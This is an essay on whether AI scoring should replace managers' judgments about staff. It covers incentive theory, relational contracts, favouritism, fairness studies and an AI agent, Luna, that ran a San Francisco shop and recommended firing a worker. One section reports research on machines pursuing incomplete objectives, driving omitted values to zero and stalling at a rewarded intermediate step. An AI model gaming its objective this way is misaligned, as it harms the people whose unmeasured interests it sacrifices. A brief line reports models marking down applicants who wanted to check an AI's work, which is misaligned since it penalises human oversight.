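1 / (1 + rσ²/2)

where σ² is the variance of the noise and r is how strongly the employee dislikes risk. An exact count of customer service yields 0.5, so the noisy rating is better as long as rσ² is below 2. The finding that ratings depend heavily on who gives them therefore doesn't settle whether a firm should replace them with counts. It has to ask how much of the job the counts would cover.

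This comparison slightly favors managers because it assumes that their errors are random. If flattery raises a rating, it is another a3, and the employee will do too much of it. A manager who values only what she sees is also using a distorted measure. Still, the model gives employers a reason to tolerate quite a lot of noise in exchange for wider coverage.

Baker's earlier paper, *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992), adds that a measure can fail even when it moves with results on average. Employees often know things about the situation that the employer doesn't. A salesperson may know that one customer needs a week of patient advice and will then buy for years, while another will sign today and cancel in a month. If both sales count the same, she has a reason to spend the week on customers like the second. Baker considers a measure useful if it responds to effort in the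 same situations as the firm's value does.

### What happens when software pursues the measure

Fatigue limits how far employees will pursue a bad measure, and so does the pride most of them take in their work. Software has neither limit. AI researchers have noticed that this problem with software resembles the economists' problem, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the two as closely related.

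*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves how badly an incomplete objective can turn out in theory. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a machine an objective that mentions only some of them. More of each attribute is always better, but resources are limited. The machine maximizes its objective, which the person never changes.

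If this process settles, every attribute that the objective omits ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes, and get a better score.

Their main theorem is that the person's overall welfare eventually falls below any given level, however good the starting point and whichever attributes the objective includes. This needs two further conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which roughly holds if each attribute has diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to lower welfare that much. Without the first condition, the guarantee fails for at least some objectives.

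Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they tell it to maximise only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four quantities can total at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each and the other two at about 6.8 each, which gives a sum of 17.6. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the sum first rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.1 each and the other two are at zero.

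The early rise matters for employers because a pilot project could easily end while the total is still going up. When a call centre begins to reward speed, for example, the first months may look good because there was some slack to remove. Nobody has yet noticed that experienced staff have stopped explaining things to new staff.

However, annual performance reviews differ greatly from what the theorem assumes. Firms revise their targets, and employees can object or leave before outcomes get arbitrarily bad. The theorem applies more directly to an AI agent left running with instructions to minimise the cost per ticket and the power to set schedules and assign work.

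Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study remedies. One is to stop the machine from changing anything that its objective omits, which is hard because nobody can list everything that matters. Another is to update the objective regularly to include the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees an improvement if the machine does not waste resources and changes the world slowly relative to the updates. It also requires a person who can see the true state of affairs, so a head office that learns about its call centres only from the dashboard could not make the updates.

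A metric that covers all useful work can still fail. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an objective that is correct except for a small reward for a step on the way to the goal. In its example, an agent that reaches the goal gets a large reward but then spends a long time back at the start. If staying at the intermediate step earns the agent a twentieth as much, it does best by staying there and never finishing. A salesperson who earns a few points for every week that a deal is "in negotiation" might be in a similar position. The paper's example is designed to show the problem, though, and most workplace targets are probably less fragile.

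### How people behave when they expect an AI evaluator

People respond to what they think a measure records, and they may be wrong about it. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, tested this in 12 studies with 13,342 participants. They expected people to believe that AI values analytical ability over emotion and intuition, and to present themselves accordingly.

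In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college and were told that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. On average, those expecting an AI rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 compared with 5.59 on a seven-point scale) and less intuitive (4.20 compared with 4.82) than those expecting a person. The difference also appeared, but was smaller, among 278 freelancers who applied for a real job as an event planner, although the platform did not allow proper random assignment.

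Another study included a group who described themselves without any assessment. They averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale, while those expecting a human assessor averaged 5.60 and those expecting an AI 5.85. So people also adjust their self-descriptions for human assessors, but less than for AI. If an employer had accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of participants would have passed under AI assessment but not under human assessment. Goergen and colleagues chose that threshold as an illustration, but other thresholds produced similar patterns.

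The belief about AI seems to cause the effect. When participants first wrote down a reason why an algorithm might be able to assess emotion and intuition, the effect reversed. When they learned that an AI would do the first assessment but a human would make the final decision, the effect shrank but did not disappear. These results give some support for telling staff exactly what a system assesses.

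These studies mainly test how believing that AI will assess them changes the way applicants describe themselves, and the effects are mostly small. An employee's manager and colleagues already know her, so she has less room to present herself differently in an annual review. The self-assessment is an exception. If staff think that software will read it, they may leave out the week they spent calming an angry client, and the software will then have no record of that work.

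In the experiment by Almog and colleagues, which used a real AI evaluator, people who expected AI evaluation produced more, but at a lower quality for a given quantity. The 208 participants wrote captions for 20 images, with a $1 bonus for each caption ranked in the top 30%. Captions averaged 251 characters among participants who expected ChatGPT to evaluate them and 229 among those who expected a human.

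The evidence that quality fell is mixed. ChatGPT gave higher average grades to people who had expected a human evaluator, while human graders gave slightly higher grades to people who had expected ChatGPT (5.07 versus 4.97 out of 9). The two kinds of grader agreed only about captions of the same length. An employer receives captions at whatever length people write them, so it is hard to say that the employer is worse off.

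The costs may matter more. Grading everything with ChatGPT cost $11.67 and took a day of programming, while three graduate students charged $6,480 in total and took an average of 54 hours each. At that price, employers can afford to score work they never scored before, and employees may then work to raise each new score.

### Teacher scores in Houston and Washington

The best real-world evidence on high-stakes scoring comes from American schools, which used statistical formulas rather than AI. A "value-added" score compares students' test results with what their earlier results would predict, and attributes the difference to the teacher.

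Houston's school district used such scores in decisions about teachers' contracts, including dismissals. A software company, SAS, calculated them with a formula it kept secret. The teachers' union sued, and in May 2017 a federal judge allowed part of the case to go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were correct. The district had told teachers that it could not correct a single score without rerunning the whole analysis, which would be expensive and might change everyone else's results. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

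The Houston ruling was mainly about secrecy and errors, though people often cite it as a broader defeat for scoring by metrics. The union also argued that the scores were too poor a guide to good teaching to be a lawful basis for dismissal, but the judge rejected this because the law allows governments to use blunt tools. The case therefore offers little evidence on whether Houston's teachers neglected what the tests left out.

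The Washington, D.C. school district is the strongest counterexample to the economists' pessimism. In 2009 it introduced IMPACT, a rating system with unusually large consequences for teachers. Those with the lowest rating lost their jobs immediately, and those with the next-lowest lost theirs if they did not improve within a year. A "highly effective" rating brought a bonus of up to $25,000, and two in a row could bring a large permanent raise.

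In *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (2015), Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff compared teachers whose scores fell just below a threshold with those just above it, since the two groups should differ little except in the consequences they faced. The threat of dismissal raised voluntary departures among low-rated teachers by 11 percentage points, an increase of more than half. Those who stayed improved by 0.27 standard deviations of teachers' scores. Teachers one good year away from the permanent raise improved by 0.24.

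These gains are on the district's own score, so teachers may only have got better at being scored. However, Adnot, Dee and colleagues later found that when low-performing teachers left, the students who came next did better in tests, by 0.21 standard deviations in maths and 0.14 in reading. That is good evidence that the system identified some weak teachers, although test results would not reveal a loss of curiosity or creative thinking.

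IMPACT also measured much more than test results. Value-added scores initially made up only half of the rating for teachers who had them. Most teachers had no such score, and about three quarters of their rating came from classroom observations. Each teacher had five observations a year, some by a school administrator and others by experienced educators from outside the school. In the terms of the worked example, the district gave weight to a2 as well as a1, and it paid for the observers. An employer that wants similar results from a dashboard alone is leaving out the observations, which were the more expensive part of the system.

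### Amazon's delivery drivers

Amazon Flex is closer to full automation. Its drivers use their own cars to deliver parcels, and an app assigns their routes, tracks their performance and sorts them into four grades from "Fantastic" to "At Risk". Bloomberg's *Fired by Bot at Amazon* (2021) reported that software had dismissed drivers over problems they could not control. Stephen Normandin, a 63-year-old army veteran in Phoenix, had delivered parcels for almost four years when Amazon dismissed him by automated email. He said the system had penalised him for problems such as locked gates at apartment complexes.

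Bloomberg described the software as algorithms, which could mean anything from fixed thresholds to machine learning. Either way, the difficulty is much the same, because the app can record that a parcel arrived late or not at all, but the record may be identical whether the driver was lazy or a gate was locked.

Some of this is what Baker calls risk, which tends to average out. Over thousands of deliveries, every driver will meet some locked gates. But a driver who regularly serves large apartment complexes will meet more of them, and more data on late parcels will not correct for that unless the system also takes the address into account. Drivers then have a reason to avoid those areas, even though people there still need their parcels.

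Bloomberg interviewed former managers and 15 drivers, four of whom said Amazon had wrongly dismissed them. Amazon replied that such accounts were anecdotal and did not reflect the experience of most drivers. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how often the system makes mistakes, and some dismissed drivers will blame the software whatever happened. The former managers' account is more worrying because it suggests that Amazon expected errors. They said the company had decided that trusting the algorithms was cheaper than paying people to investigate mistaken dismissals, as long as drivers were easy to replace. That reasoning applies less well to an engineer who takes six months to replace, but many employers have plenty of jobs more like the driver's.

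## The case for keeping managers: informal agreements and team politics

The main argument for leaving personnel decisions with managers is that automated decisions can destroy informal agreements between managers and workers, even if the software judges recorded performance perfectly. For example, an analyst may accept a dull database migration because her manager has promised to back her for the next senior post. Such promises get people to do work that isn't measured or written into a contract. Employers rarely need these agreements with workers they can replace in a week, but need them much more with an engineer who takes six months to replace.

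The analyst could ask for the promise in writing, but it would be hard to write. When she accepts the project, nobody knows which posts will open, who else will want them or how difficult the migration will be. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists the reasons economists and lawyers give for gaps in contracts. People cannot think of every contingency, drafting takes effort, and a court may be unable to verify what happened. Sometimes both sides deliberately leave a term open because they expect to know more later. Economists call a contract with gaps incomplete, and employment contracts have many gaps.

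### Why an unwritten promise holds

If no court will enforce the manager's promise, the analyst needs another reason to believe it. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) shows when she has one. In the paper's model, a firm promises a bonus if it judges that an employee has done well. After a good year, the firm can pay the bonus or claim that the work was poor and keep the money. If it cheats, the employee never trusts such a promise again, and the firm has to rely on rewards that a court could enforce, such as a commission on recorded sales.

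The firm therefore compares a saving this year with lower profits in every later year. A fixed sum every year, forever, is worth that sum divided by the interest rate, so the condition is:

largest credible promise = (yearly profit with the agreement − yearly profit without it) / interest rate

Suppose the firm earns 10 a year with the agreement and 6 without it, and the interest rate is 10%. The agreement adds 4 a year, which is worth 40 today. The firm will keep a promise of 30, because breaking it would save 30 and cost 40, but it would break a promise of 50. An employee who can see this won't do the extra work for a promise of 50, so when a promise isn't credible, the usual result is that the dull project never gets done and no promise is broken.

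The interest rate in the formula also has to account for the chance that the relationship ends. Baker and colleagues replace the ordinary rate s with (s + q)/(1 − q), where q is the probability that the relationship ends in a given year. If s is 10% and q is 20%, the adjusted rate is 37.5%, and the largest credible promise falls from 40 to about 10.7. An employer that tells its analysts that AI will probably do their jobs in a few years should expect them to discount its promises in the same way.

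IBM in the early 1990s is one of the paper's examples. As profits fell and the outlook for mainframe computers worsened, the company gave up its policy of lifetime employment. It offered early retirement that it called voluntary, though many employees suspected it was not, and began to judge its business units on revenue, profit and similar figures. The model predicts this when a relationship loses value, although a company in trouble has other reasons to monitor its finances closely.

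In the model, one broken promise ends all trust. Real employees sometimes forgive a broken promise or never find out about it, but a firm usually has many people watching. Gossip helps enforce these agreements, because the result also holds when each employee stays for only one period, as long as every newcomer learns how the firm treated the others.

### How a better measure can break a promise

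Suppose the firm now buys software that measures individual output more accurately. Without the informal agreement, it could now earn 9 a year instead of 6. Its profit with the agreement is still 10. The largest credible promise is now (10 − 9)/0.10 = 10, so a promise of 20, which was safe before, is no longer credible. If no smaller promise will do, profit falls from 10 to 9. The better measure reduces profit because the firm now has less to lose if its employees stop trusting it.

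This example holds the profit under the agreement fixed, but a firm can often use the new measure and the promise together, which the full model allows. The model describes a measure's distortion by how much the measure's response to effort varies between situations when the true value of the effort stays the same. A perfect measure has a distortion of zero. A success is worth 1 to the firm, so bonuses that add up to 1 would give the employee ideal incentives. The table applies the model's equations to the example that Baker and colleagues plot, with an interest rate of 8%. The last column compares the value of the work, minus the cost of the effort, with the best possible result.

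| Distortion of the measure | Promised bonus | Bonus tied to the measure | Share of the ideal surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 93% |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 94% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 87% |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.91 | 91% |

When the measure's distortion falls from 3 to 1, the firm loses more than a third of the surplus. In that range the measure is good enough to undermine the promise but too poor to replace it. The distortion would have to fall to about 0.06 before the firm did as well as it had with a bad measure and a credible promise. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), the journal version of the paper, makes the stronger claim that effective explicit contracts can make every informal one impossible, including some that would have worked perfectly.

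The top rows of the table show that the opposite can also happen. When the distortion is above about 3.2, the measure is so poor that the firm would rather close than rely on it alone. Improving the measure a little does not make the firm more tempted to break its promise, because it would still close if it did. The improvement also makes the continuing relationship more profitable, so the firm can credibly promise slightly more. At an interest rate of 9%, the promise and the measure sometimes work together when neither would work alone.

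Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment, seems to be a case of this kind. Its factory workers got about half their pay from piece rates and the rest from a year-end bonus that depended on a supervisor's opinion of their dependability, ideas and cooperation. These bonuses took half of the company's profit before tax and bonuses, so the company was strongly tempted to cut them. Baker and colleagues argue that the piece rates made the workers so productive that the company had too much to lose by breaking their trust.

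Whether an AI score helps or harms informal agreements therefore depends on how well the firm would do with the score alone. For work that software hardly captures, such as basic research, a score is unlikely to tempt anyone to break a promise. The risk may be higher in sales, programming and help-desk work, where the records are informative enough to seem sufficient. The company cases were chosen to illustrate the theory, and none involves AI, so their percentages are not forecasts. The cases do show that a firm doesn't necessarily gain when its measure becomes more accurate.

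Managers can also use their discretion to correct a flawed measure. Investment banks can count a trader's profits every day, yet they decide a large part of traders' pay by judgment. A manager who knows that a courier spent the month delivering to locked apartment complexes can discount the late parcels. In a second model, Baker and colleagues show why a firm may want to state exactly what it measures but leave open how much weight the measure carries. This lets the manager correct for luck and gaming, but it requires employees to trust the firm, because the firm is most tempted to cheat when an employee deserves a large correction.

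### When the person who promised no longer decides

The formula assumes that whoever decides on the reward knows about the promise and would lose something by breaking it. If the analyst's firm starts basing promotions on a software-generated ranking, neither may be true. Her manager remembers the promise but can no longer keep it, and the executives who approve the ranking have never heard of it. The firm still loses her trust, and probably her colleagues' trust, but no one takes that loss into account.

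Informal promises are also broken when a manager resigns or a firm reorganises, and companies survive that. But a manager's resignation affects only the promises made to one team, while a new company-wide system can break those made to every team in a single promotion round. Managers then have little to offer people for doing dull work except money, if they control any.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the objective that designers give an AI system to an incomplete contract, and argue that gaps in it are routine and largely unavoidable. In their main example, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. A vase later appears in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward does not mention vases. A human worker with the same instructions and pay per box would walk around the vase.

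The worker's contract, however, includes terms that aren't written down. She knows that breaking things at work is wrong, that her employer could charge her for the vase or dismiss her, and that she would feel ashamed. Courts, customs and other people's opinions supply these terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers cannot fix the problem by listing every norm in advance, because norms vary too much with the situation. They want AI systems that can consult the same outside sources people do.

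The paper predates today's language models, which have learned a great deal about how people treat vases. The analyst's promotion is a harder case. A system can learn from general norms that firms ought to keep their promises, but not that her manager made her one over coffee in March. Someone has to supply that fact, and the decision has to take it into account.

A firm could ask managers to record their promises so the software can take them into account. This would help with simple promises, such as extra leave after a busy season. It is less useful for a promise like "I will back you", which means that the manager will argue for an employee if she does well, unless someone much better turns up. Once the promise is in a database, the employee may read it as a guarantee, so the manager may prefer to promise nothing.

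Software does have one advantage here, because it can stick to a rule that a person would be tempted to abandon. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts discuss this temptation in a chapter of *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (Alt and Shepsle, 1990). A firm may want to motivate its staff by promising to promote the most productive employee. But when the post opens, it would rather choose the person with the best training for it. Employees foresee this and stop believing the promise. Executives cannot fully commit to such a promise while they keep the right to intervene. An automated rule that always promotes the top performer would solve the problem, as long as executives cannot change it afterwards and recorded performance is what the firm wants to reward.

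Automation can strengthen promises that a firm can state precisely but weaken those it can't. The less precise promises probably matter more in jobs where managers have to ask for unusual favours, though there seem to be no figures on how often they do.

Automation may also weaken managers' reasons to learn about their staff. A model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole separates the formal right to decide from real influence over the outcome. In it, a subordinate who expects the boss to overrule him has less reason to gather information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the model to discuss how human control affects an AI system, but it was originally about people, and it also applies to a manager whose recommendations the software usually overrides. She has less reason to find out why a project slipped. After a few years, the firm may conclude, perhaps correctly, that its managers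 have little information that the software lacks.

### Lobbying as waste and as information

A manager who can keep promises can also respond to flattery. Employees know this and spend time on lobbying, or influence activity, instead of productive work. Milgrom and Roberts (1988) argue that lobbying is a rational response to how organisations get their information, because the people who know most about a decision often have a personal stake in it. The analyst, for example, knows best how the migration went, and she has good reason to describe it favourably.

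Their chapter in Alt and Shepsle's collection divides the costs into three groups. First, people waste time. Candidates polish their credentials at the expense of their current work, and others try to find out what is on the agenda and how it affects them. Second, executives make worse decisions because employees withhold or distort information. Third, the defences against lobbying have costs of their own, for example when a rule excludes useful facts.

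Telling managers to ignore lobbying does not work, because once an employee has supplied a relevant fact, the firm does better by using it, and employees know this in advance. The firm has to give up some of its discretion instead. Milgrom and Roberts (1988) consider three ways to discourage lobbying: keeping people away from the decision-makers, choosing criteria that favour those who do well in productive work, and paying people directly to spend their time better. In their analysis, an efficient firm uses payment only as a last resort.

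An automated rule seems well suited to the first two, because employees cannot curry favour with it and its designers can tie it to current output. This is the best economic argument for automating some personnel decisions. Milgrom's (1988) *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design* recommends restricting discretion above all where a decision matters a lot to employees but little to the organisation. Holiday dates, desks and unpopular shifts often fit that description. If three nurses are equally able to work on Christmas Eve, the hospital gains nothing from having each of them plead with the ward manager. The argument is weaker for choosing who runs the ward, because a bad choice could do the hospital great harm.

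For decisions like the second, the case against lobbying is weaker because lobbying carries information. A team leader who argues for a quiet technician in a calibration meeting is engaging in politics, but she may also be the only person there who knows that colleagues bring him the cases they can't solve. Milgrom and Roberts accept this, and expect a firm that restricts communication to make worse decisions because it fails to use information its employees have. They also warn that other defences against lobbying can put less qualified people in key positions and lead valued employees to quit for better pay.

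Listeners can also correct for a speaker's interests. A finance director who knows that one department pads its requests by a tenth can reduce them accordingly. Milgrom and Roberts think such corrections work when the speaker's motives are clear, but fail when motives are mixed or the subject is too complex for an outsider. Experienced managers probably often make these corrections without noticing. They also remember who owes whom a favour, such as when one team has lent another its staff. But a new executive lacks this knowledge, and a confident speaker can mislead even an experienced one.

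Software is also unlikely to end team politics. People lobby whoever has authority, and somebody has to decide what the system counts and how heavily. A sales director who used to argue for one salesperson at a time would have reason to argue for a formula that favours sales. Such arguments would be less frequent, which would save time, but each would affect many more people.

Central standards also attract politics because people compare themselves with those who have a better deal. Milgrom and Roberts describe how Tenneco, then America's largest conglomerate, bought Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980 and planned to run it as an independent subsidiary. Houston had been paying key staff large bonuses for production. A Tenneco executive said that the company had to apply the same pay standard to everyone. Within a year, Tenneco had lost 34% of Houston's managers and 25% of its exploration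 staff, and could no longer keep Houston as a separate unit.

Milgrom and Roberts suspect that executives saw a chance to save money, or that staff elsewhere envied Houston's pay. People leave after takeovers for many reasons, so the case proves little by itself, but it is a fair warning to a firm that wants one scoring system for all its divisions. Such a system removes the luck of having a generous boss, but it may also remove arrangements that local managers made for good reasons.

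### Favouritism

Some managers reward people because they like them. Prendergast and Topel (1996), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, model a supervisor who cares about his own pay and also, positively or negatively, about a subordinate's. The firm has some information of its own about the subordinate, and it fines the supervisor when his report differs from it. He then distorts his report by:

bias = strength of his liking × weight of the report in pay / size of the penalty

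If a firm doubles the share of an employee's pay that depends on a supervisor's rating, it doubles the bias in that rating. Prendergast and Topel cite a study of the US Navy in which supervisors adjusted ratings to get the outcomes they wanted. Firms can protect themselves by making pay depend less on ratings, or by relying on facts that a supervisor can't alter, such as seniority. Seniority is a crude measure because it reveals little about effort, but nobody can inflate it for a friend. An AI score based on work records could serve the same purpose and would usually be more informative.

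AI also makes it easy to check every manager's rating against a score and to question the ones that differ. The drawback in the model is that a supervisor who is penalised for disagreeing with the firm's information will try to guess what it is. Suppose everyone expects a result of 100 and he observes 120. If half the variation he sees reflects real talent and half is error, his best guess of the firm's figure is 110, so he reports 110 even if he has no favourites. He shifts both good and bad ratings toward the expected result. By the same logic, he has little reason to mention anything he expects the software to have missed, although that is the information the firm needs from him.

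One option is to use supervisors' opinions for some purposes and not for others. Prendergast and Topel find that, in the special case where employees don't mind risk, the firm should set pay entirely by its own information and use the supervisor's report only to assign people to jobs. The supervisor then has no reason to lie, because his report doesn't affect pay. This agrees with the evidence from the retail chain, where supervisors' biased ratings of potential still helped to predict who would do well after promotion. But a promotion both changes someone's job and raises their pay, so a firm can't fully separate the two.

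The model also implies that favouritism can benefit a firm. Supervisors enjoy power over others and may accept lower pay to have it. If this saving exceeds the cost of arbitrary ratings and bad job assignments, the firm should give them more power. The arithmetic is right, but it relies on the firm compensating employees for the risk of having a boss who dislikes them, and few employees can negotiate such a payment. If the people a boss dislikes are mostly women or members of a minority, the firm also has a discrimination problem, which the model leaves out of its costs.

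On balance, favouritism is a good reason to limit what a single manager can decide, but a weaker reason to remove managers from the process. A firm could instead ask several people who know the employee, since the employee will find it harder to play to the preferences of a whole committee. Baker and colleagues give university promotion committees as an example.

### Why employees distrust algorithmic decisions

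Informal agreements also depend on employees wanting to stay, so it matters whether they think the firm's decisions are fair. *When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) reports four laboratory experiments with 798 participants in total and another experiment with 1,654 university employees. In most comparisons, people thought an algorithm's decision was less fair than the same decision by humans, even though an algorithm has no friends to favor.

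In the first experiment, 199 people recruited online read about a company that was promoting or laying off half its workforce. Either managers or an algorithm chose the people, taking "a variety of factors" into account. Participants rated the managers 4.92 out of 7 for fairness and the algorithm 4.21. On average, they guessed that the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did (7.5 compared with 6.0), and they thought it was just as good with numbers such as hours worked. But they expected it to give less weight to leadership, attitude and potential, and this belief accounted for part of the difference in fairness ratings.

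The larger experiment is more relevant to employers, but its results are more modest. Employees of a private university read about a new process for deciding raises, pay cuts, promotions and layoffs. Either a "Human Resources Team" or a "Human Resources Algorithm" would evaluate them on either quantities, such as project completion rates, or qualities, such as leadership skills. The proposal was believable because the staff knew changes in personnel practices were coming, but the university did not introduce it.

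| Average score out of 7 | Fairness | Commitment to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Human team | 3.52 | 3.80 |
| Algorithm | 3.35 | 3.63 |
| Qualitative factors | 3.58 | 3.83 |
| Quantitative factors | 3.30 | 3.60 |

Employees scored the team only slightly higher than the algorithm, and gave neither a good score. Their scores depended more on what the process considered than on who ran it. A personnel department that judges people only by numbers should therefore expect complaints even if it uses no software. Still, the algorithm remained at a disadvantage when employees were told that it considered leadership and attitude.

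The last two experiments help to explain why. In one, 197 students read about an annual review that used sales, customer surveys and a video in which employees could put their results in context. Participants rated the review as less fair when an algorithm conducted it than when a human did (3.87 compared with 4.35). They also agreed more strongly that the algorithm's review would reduce them to a number, and less strongly that it would take into account how the facts fitted together. In the other, 213 students prepared for a video interview that they believed could lead to job opportunities. A detailed description of the criteria made the process seem fairer when a human would judge them, but not when an algorithm would. With little description, they rated the two processes as about equally fair. So the participants doubted that an algorithm could use context properly even if it had it.

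Adding people to the process helped only if they were in charge. In the remaining experiment, 189 people rated the fairness of a company's process for setting year-end bonuses. They found it fairer when a human team decided and could consult an algorithm than when an algorithm decided and the team could adjust the result by up to 10%. An employer that keeps its managers mainly to approve small corrections may so get little of the goodwill it hopes for.

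These are opinions about hypothetical or proposed decisions, and the experiments predate reviews by modern language models. People who have since used a chatbot that discusses their work in detail might be less sure that software reduces them to a number. The experiments also didn't test whether the algorithm's decisions would be worse. An employee can be wrong about what a system considers, but it still hurts the firm if she leaves because of that belief.

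It is also unclear whether employees would change their minds if they were told that an algorithm was less biased. Newman and colleagues based their study on the idea that algorithms can remove human prejudice, but in the conditions they describe, they never told participants that the algorithm did this. They leave testing that message to future research. They found no difference in the effect by gender or ethnicity, unlike the research on minority employees that Reworked described. Experience with a particular boss may matter more than either, but the researchers did not ask participants about it.

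## Can language models understand the context that metrics leave out?

Participants in the fairness experiments by Newman and colleagues doubted that an algorithm could judge how the facts about a person fit together. The doubt was reasonable because workplace software at the time mostly processed numbers. Language models can read a year of emails, chats and meeting notes, and defenders of AI management argue that this gives them far more context than a dashboard provides. For example, a technician's ticket count doesn't show that she helps her colleagues, but the chat log may contain many messages thanking her.

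Critics point out that people never write down much of what matters at work. Even when they do, the model must have that information when it makes a decision and give it sensible weight. An AI manager at a shop in San Francisco lost track of a policy it had written itself, and in a study of job applications, models marked people down for wanting to check an AI's work.

### What a model can read

Investment banks suit the defenders' case well because so much of their work passes through documents and messages. Shen (2025), in *GenAI on Wall Street*, lists where a team's knowledge is stored: shared folders, internal web pages, group emails, Teams or Slack chats and written procedures. Online meetings add transcripts, which a model can turn into minutes within seconds. Shen imagines a bank with 42 procedures for halting automated trading in an emergency. A compliance officer who wants a single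 standard could have a model compare them, finishing the job in a few hours instead of the week or longer it used to take.

Another of Shen's examples shows more clearly how language models differ from older software. Two clients ask for a price on the same financial product. One ends a list of terms with "3.5, 1500K", while the other writes "1.5mm; 3.5%" and puts the date last. An experienced trader sees that both mean a threshold return of 3.5% on $1.5 million. Programmers would struggle to write rules for every way a client might phrase this, but a language model can usually infer the meaning from the rest of the message.

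The same ability would be useful in a performance review. If someone writes "ask Dana, she sorted this last time", a model can infer that people rely on Dana, even though she closed no ticket.

Shen draws on experience in finance and on thought experiments, not on tests, and none of the examples involves judging staff. Still, the basic point is hard to dispute, because a model can read a year of messages from a manager's twelve direct reports, which the manager will not reread before writing their reviews.

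### Work that leaves no record

Shen's examples also show the limits of the written record. When an employee called John leaves, his colleague Alice can ask a model how to do parts of his job because he left behind files and group emails, but she can't ask it about anything he never wrote down. Shen also describes new employees who have to pester busy teammates because the official guides don't cover everything. Answering them is useful work, but if the teammates answer aloud, there is no record of it.

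Meetings are only partly an exception. Legal or regulatory rules sometimes prevent a firm from recording them, so the model has only someone's handwritten notes. Shen warns that even with a full transcript, a model's minutes may omit critical points that seemed "statistically insignificant". A model might leave out a manager's promise to back an analyst for a senior post if it took up one sentence in an hour-long discussion of a database.

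Employees tell their managers some things only because nobody records them. An employee may tell her manager that her father is dying because she trusts the manager not to put it in a file. If a system stored every conversation, she might say nothing, and then the manager wouldn't know why her work had slipped and the system would have no record of the reason.

Adding accurate but incomplete information can also make an evaluation worse. Suppose two technicians each close 40 tickets a month and spend ten hours helping colleagues. Ana answers questions in the team chat, while Ben walks over to people's desks. A ticket count misses this help but correctly ranks the two as equals. A model that also reads the chat credits Ana with ten hours of help and Ben with none, so it wrongly ranks her higher.

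This could affect whole groups of staff. People who work remotely leave more text than people on a hospital ward or a factory floor, and fluent writers make a better impression than colleagues working in a second language. An employer that adds messages to its reviews should therefore check whose work they cover, as well as how much they add in total.

Language models can recover some of this missing context by asking questions, as their defenders point out. A model could interview each employee's colleagues about who helped them, which few managers have time to do. That would reveal a lot of work that no file mentions. But it depends on people being willing to talk to a system that keeps their answers, and on the system asking about the right things. For example, nobody is likely to ask about a promise unless they already suspect that someone made one.

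### The AI manager of Andon Market

Language models manage people in few real workplaces. The best-documented one is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells books, candles, prints and games. Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up, signed a three-year lease and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access. The company told Luna to open a shop and make a profit.

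Luna had far more context than most workplace software. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, lists access to the bank account, sales data, email, Slack and a phone system. The agent could also watch the shop through security cameras. It interviewed applicants by phone and offered some work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. Fortune (2026) reported that the staff legally work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay.

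Luna wrote a staff handbook six days before hiring one of these workers. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), the policy was a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and possible dismissal for repeated lateness. The worker then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a report in The Decoder, adds that the worker once opened the shop 68 minutes late, bought snacks on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission. Luna formally logged six of the 17 late arrivals and let the other 11 pass.

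By then the handbook had dropped out of Luna's working memory. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that runs for months has to store older material elsewhere and search for it when it becomes relevant. Luna could have looked up its attendance policy at any time, but for weeks it did not.

Andon Labs staff eventually intervened, telling Luna to do "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and to consider whether the worker was "really the right fit". Luna found the handbook but at first proposed a milder step than dismissal. A researcher then pointed out that the worker had already had several formal conversations, including written warnings. Luna went through the whole history and recommended dismissal, citing the lateness, the misuse of company money, the ignored instructions and general unreliability. It suggested a final written warning with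 a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. Humans at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal.

Andon Labs wrote that this was, to its knowledge, the first time an AI boss had fired a human employee. Amazon's software had dismissed drivers by automated email years earlier, so Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* more accurately calls it the first known case involving a large language model. Even that gives Luna a lot of credit, and the headline of Perrigo's *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (2026) suggests a more independent decision than Luna made.

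### Where the accounts of the dismissal conflict

The reports differ on two things that affect how much anyone can learn from the case, and one is which model was used. The Star and TechFeed name Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, while The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* names Claude Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model. An April entry in the OECD's AI incident database mentions both Anthropic and Google models, so Andon Labs may have changed models.

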